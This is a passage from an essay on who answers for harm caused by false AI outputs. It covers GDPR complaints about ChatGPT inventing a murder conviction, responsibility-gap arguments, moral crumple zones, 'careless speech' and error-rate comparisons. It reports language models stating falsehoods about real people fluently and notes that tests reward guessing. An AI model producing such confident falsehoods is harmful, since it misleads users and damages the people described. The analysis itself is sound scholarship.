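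The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data could remain in the model.

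Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. The Austrian regulator passed the first to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU office, and the Irish regulator told TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still working on it. noyb directed the Norwegian complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping to keep the case in Norway. If a complaint about a date of birth takes years, the right to correction "without delay" does little to help the person concerned.

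In May 2024, a taskforce of European data protection regulators concluded that warning users about errors helps to prevent misunderstandings but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The taskforce thereby largely rejected OpenAI's best argument, which is that a chatbot produces probable text and users are told to check it, so nobody should treat its answers as a record. The conclusion seems right for someone like Holmen, because the correct details in the answer about him make the false ones easier to believe.

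Deciding what counts as a reasonable step is harder. A developer cannot check every sentence a model might produce about people in Europe, but it can make the model decline to describe private individuals unless a source supports the answer, and act quickly when someone reports a false accusation. Blocking a name altogether is a crude remedy because it also hides true information and affects other people with the same name.

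The GDPR also covers some harm that product liability does not. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for financial and non-material damage, and the EU Court of Justice has held that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. A claimant must still prove actual damage from a breach, but the organisation must prove that it was not responsible. Holmen could therefore seek compensation for distress without a psychiatric diagnosis. The solar company whose customers left after a false AI summary could not use these rules in Europe, because they protect only living individuals.

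A separate directive places a similar duty on police forces that investigate or prevent crime. They must, as far as practicable, check the quality of personal data before passing it on, and must distinguish facts from personal assessments. The directive would cover a false claim about a named supporter in a police report, but an invented match between two clubs is not personal data, so data protection law would not have required the fictional police force to check it.

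## Who is to blame when nobody meant to deceive

A person can deserve blame for skipping a check even where no law requires one, as with the invented West Ham match in the West Midlands police report. Blame is easiest to assign when someone lies, because a liar knows that a statement is false and wants others to believe it. Few people in the cases above seem to have lied. No inquiry has found that the West Midlands intelligence manager knew the match was invented, and Copilot is not a person who could be held responsible for it.

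### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm a learning machine does. The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can control what happens.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves in some other way. If a candle burns down a house, the fault lies with whoever lit it, unless the candle exploded.
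3. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on its data and surroundings, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for the harm it does in that case.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower. A lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will perform well on average, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias thought that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, that doesn't establish who is responsible for an error. Society could give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

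The argument works best for machines that keep learning while people use them. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) explain in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a language model's output depends on fixed internal settings, the user's prompt and chance. A developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use, which the lift manufacturer could not do. But nobody can test every question. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, that behaviour also changes when a developer updates the model or a deployer changes the documents it searches.

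The German cosmetic clinic tried a version of this argument in court, and lost largely because it had stopped the false answers so easily.

### Which replies succeed

The best reply is that somebody chose to deploy the system. A deployer may be unable to predict a particular false answer but can predict that there will be some. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. The commander can be culpable for deciding to use it. Matthias's point about statistics does not defeat this reply. A driver who knows that their brakes are failing can't predict which pedestrian they will hit but is still to blame for driving.

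The reply holds wherever somebody left out a reasonable precaution, as in most of the cases above. The police could have consulted a fixture list, the lawyers could have looked up their precedents, and Anthropic could have checked that its security tests had no internet connection. But the reply does not make deployers culpable for every error. If a doctor reads a note carefully while the appointment is fresh in their memory and still misses an omission, there may be nobody to blame.

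It is also an exaggeration that nobody can foresee a particular error. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a method that asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the spread (called entropy) is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The maximum entropy for three groups is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the model's answers vary enough that someone should check them. DeepSeek's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have triggered the same warning. The method misses errors that a model repeats consistently, so it can't replace verification, but a developer who could have used the method and did not has less of an excuse.

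Another reply accepts that there is a gap but denies that it matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute it to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. When a bridge collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept AI systems on similar terms, if using them reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person and keeps failures "as low as technologically feasible".

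Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some harms are nobody's fault, but object that this standard would let engineers decide how much risk other people must bear. They also point out that AI, unlike bridge-building, has no settled standard of reasonable care. Europe's accuracy standard is still unfinished, which supports them. Simpson and Müller's reply therefore succeeds only where courts or lawmakers, not just developers, have decided what level of risk is tolerable.

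Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A careful doctor misses an omission in an AI-written note |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI system's diagnosis |
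| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions | A chief constable gives MPs the wrong source for an invented match |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Hospital managers fill the time a scribe saves with more appointments |

Large organisations had these gaps in responsibility long before AI, because many people can each contribute a little to a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. Strict liability can compensate the victim but leave the gaps open. A rich company may treat compensation as a business cost, and risky conduct that happens to injure nobody goes unpunished.

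Making the software's workings easier to understand is also not enough, because an explanation after the event may come too late for anyone to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to ensure that at least one person involved in a system's design or use understands its limits and can accept responsibility for what it does. This is a demanding condition, because a manager who knows the limits may have little motivation to act on them, and a user who is motivated to act may not know them.

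### When the nearest human takes the blame

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, and so protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and ran it. Elish also writes that human operators tend to become "liability sponges".

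Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading from another tank convinced the operators that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they were acting on wrong information, in a plant whose managers had ignored recurring faults and skimped on maintenance.

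A person who did something wrong can therefore still be a moral crumple zone, if the blame they receive is out of proportion to the knowledge, time and authority they had to do better.

The principal at Kenwood High School fits the description fairly well. Opening the alert on a phone could hide the message that cancelled it, much as the Pennsylvania control room did not show the water level, and the district's rules were unclear. She could still have called the central security office before going to the resource officer, so she had some control. The students have sued the software company and the county as well as individual officials, which makes it less likely that one person will take all the blame.

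The lawyers in *Mata* do not fit it. They could have looked up every case in a few minutes, and they stood by the invented ones after the other side questioned them. The West Midlands intelligence manager is a mixed case, because the manager skipped an easy check but so did more senior officers.

The risk seems greatest for a doctor with no time to read AI-written notes, or an officer who has seconds to approve a target and has never seen the model's error rate. Both are allowed to reject the output but lack the time or information to judge it. An employer that puts someone in this position deserves most of the blame if that person misses an error.

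### Careless speech and a duty to aim at truth

Most of the criticism so far has been of people who failed to check an output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, place more responsibility on developers. They use the term *careless speech* for text that answers a factual question, that a reader would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven faults:

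- it contains wrong or invented facts;
- it relies on sources from a single viewpoint;
- it leaves out important context;
- it gives no sign of uncertainty;
- it cites no sources;
- it cites sources that are not the basis for the text;
- it summarises its sources inaccurately.

"Careless speech" is broader than confident falsehood, because it also covers answers that are accurate but one-sided. It is also a criticism of the developer's choices, since a model cannot itself be careful or careless. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for the speech of someone who wants to persuade and doesn't care whether what they say is true. Wachter and colleagues think this doesn't quite describe current models, because developers train them partly for accuracy. They object that developers weigh accuracy against aims such as helpfulness and profit instead of treating it as an overriding requirement.

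Wachter and colleagues worry more about small errors that only an expert would notice than about obvious hallucinations. One such error may not harm anybody enough to justify a lawsuit. But people repeat the errors, and developers train later models on text that contains them, so shared knowledge may gradually get worse. Wachter and colleagues compare this to environmental damage, which also builds up without an obvious victim.

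"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited duties of this kind in European law, mostly for particular professions and public institutions. The paper's most promising precedent is a 2013 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google's autocomplete had added "fraud" and "Scientology" to the name of a businessman who had no link to either. The court held Google responsible for its suggestions, but required it to act only after someone had told it about a violation. Google then also had to prevent similar violations. That falls well short of a duty to be accurate from the start. The case also concerned damage to a reputation, which most careless speech does not cause.

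Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new legal duty for developers to take steps to align their models with the truth, draw on diverse sources, report how they do this and involve the public. Wachter argued in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that current incentives favour limiting liability and maximising profit over making models more truthful. Tests that reward guessing are one example of how other goals can take priority over accuracy.

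One objection is that the duty threatens free speech. A government that can punish a developer for untruthful answers about a war or an election could use this power to suppress accurate ones. Developers who feared a penalty might also make their models refuse sensitive questions, which would deprive users of lawful information. Wachter and colleagues warn that a model's refusal to discuss subjects such as genocide can help erase those events from history, and a badly written duty could cause this harm.

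A related objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues answer that no public or private body should be the sole judge of truth, and that the duty they propose concerns how a model's claims are supported, not which theory of truth is correct. But they accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular output is careless speech, which makes fines for individual answers hard to defend.

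Both objections are much weaker against a narrower duty. A law could require developers to give models credit for answering "I don't know" in their own tests, show sources for factual claims, publish error rates and correct proven errors that people report. A regulator could find, without settling any political dispute, that a developer had ignored repeated complaints about an invented murder conviction. Most of the falsehoods in the cases above concern facts that nobody seriously disputes, such as whether a precedent exists or a patient has an allergy. The proposed duty to represent diverse viewpoints is harder to defend, since a regulator would have to decide which viewpoints deserve to be included.

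### Whether it is enough to make fewer errors than people

Developers and deployers often defend their systems by comparing them with people, who also invent memories, misread notes and accuse the wrong person. They argue that if an AI system makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, using it is right because fewer people will suffer. This is a serious argument, since a patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off if a human made the mistake.

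Most of the systems in these cases assist people rather than replace them, though, so the realistic comparison is between the errors a person makes with the system and without it. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts who switched to the AI system's side of the threshold went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Even a fair comparison of average error rates leaves out four things.

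**The same error can reach many people at once.** Suppose doctors give wrong advice on 4% of questions about combining drugs, and a popular AI system does so on 2%. A patient gets a second opinion, and any disagreement leads to a proper check. If the two doctors' errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of questions. If both pass on the system's answer, both are wrong on 2% of questions, 12.5 times as many. The real difference would be smaller, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and share some mistakes. A developer can correct a known error for every user at once, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of doctors. But somebody has to discover the error first, and that is less likely when clinics agree with each other.

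**Fluent errors are harder to catch.** People who are unsure often hesitate or leave a blank, but Chaturvedi and colleagues stress that the tone of a language model's answer is no reliable guide to whether evidence supports it. Readers may rely on tone anyway. Bertina and Shakeri describe research in which people who could not directly judge the quality of advice relied on fluent language and a confident manner. Comparisons between people and AI systems should therefore count the errors that remain after checking. If people make errors in 4% of documents and their colleagues catch three-quarters of them, 1% of documents go out with an error. If an AI system makes errors in only 2% but reviewers catch just a quarter of them, 1.5% go out with an error.

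**The people who bear the risk may not receive the benefit.** Whisper's errors, for example, fell more heavily on people who struggle to find words. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have a speech disorder, and human typists make a serious error in 3% of records. A new system makes one in 1% of most patients' records but in 10% of those of patients with a speech disorder:

| Patients | Errors by typists | Errors by the system |
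|---|---|---|
| No speech disorder (9,500) | 285 | 95 |
| Speech disorder (500) | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 145 |

The total number of errors falls by more than half, but the number in the smaller group more than triples. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to judging systems by their totals alone because this ignores fairness and individual rights. The hospital could keep the typists for the 500 patients, which would leave 110 errors in total and make no group worse off. The unfairness is harder to remove when the people affected gain nothing, like the football supporters the police wanted to exclude.

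**Not using a system can also do harm.** Matthias describes software that checks tissue samples for lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Refusing to use it because it is less accurate than a good pathologist would be a mistake if the patients would otherwise get no diagnosis. Matthias thought human verification was impossible here, since nobody would need the machine if an expert were available, but the clinic could send only the positive samples to a distant pathologist, who would catch false alarms before treatment began.

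This last consideration is a good reason to use an imperfect system where help is scarce, but a much weaker one where the deployer had an easy and reliable alternative. The police did not need Copilot to find an old football result, and Air Canada could have sent passengers to the page with its refund policy. A lower error rate than people's is a strong reason to deploy a system only if the lower rate holds after checking and for each group at risk. Even then, it doesn't excuse a deployer from taking simple precautions against the errors that remain.

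### What affected persons are owed

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that organisations routinely deploy language models without a named person who answers for them, a record of how an output was produced, or a defined way to correct it. Someone who never chose to use the system is least able to make up for these omissions, and has a reasonable claim to notice, reasons, correction and compensation.

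Notice to the affected person should include the claim itself as well as the fact that someone used AI. If West Midlands Police had shown Maccabi Tel Aviv the sentence about West Ham, the club could have replied at once that there had been no such match. Learning only that AI had helped with the report would not have told it which claim to check. The police can't disclose all their intelligence, but past football fixtures are public information. Where secrecy is necessary, an independent person could test the evidence on the affected person's behalf.

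The person or body that made a decision has to give the reasons for it. "The system flagged you" explains why an officer looked at someone but does not justify handcuffing them. The deployer should be able to name the evidence it relied on and the person who checked it, though it need not explain the mathematics inside the model. This is hard if a contractor controls the information. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in systems that some American states used to allocate welfare. A public body can prevent this by buying a system only if the contract gives it access to the records.

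**Correction** has to reach everyone who received the falsehood. Removing an invented drug habit from a patient's notes does little good if an insurer keeps an old copy. Correcting the model itself may be harder. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that people lose practical control over their personal data once a model has absorbed it, even if they remove it from the web. Researchers are working on "knowledge editing", a way to change particular facts in a model without damaging its other abilities. Until such methods are dependable, developers can filter a known falsehood out of the answers, as the German clinic did.

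Compensation need not depend on finding somebody to blame. Matthias noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through taxes or insurance. Otherwise the victim bears the whole cost, while others benefit from the system. For serious harm such as injury or wrongful detention, it seems fairer for the deployer or developer to pay the victim first and then dispute with the other how to split the cost. Both gained from the system and can insure against its errors. Applying the same rule to every false sentence could expose them to unlimited claims, so a quick correction and an apology may be enough for minor errors.

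Compensating people for harm doesn't replace explaining the decisions that led to it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that some of the blame also belonged to Uber, which was testing unfinished technology on public roads, and to the state authorities that had allowed it in order to attract technology companies. In their view, both owed the victim's relatives an explanation of those choices.
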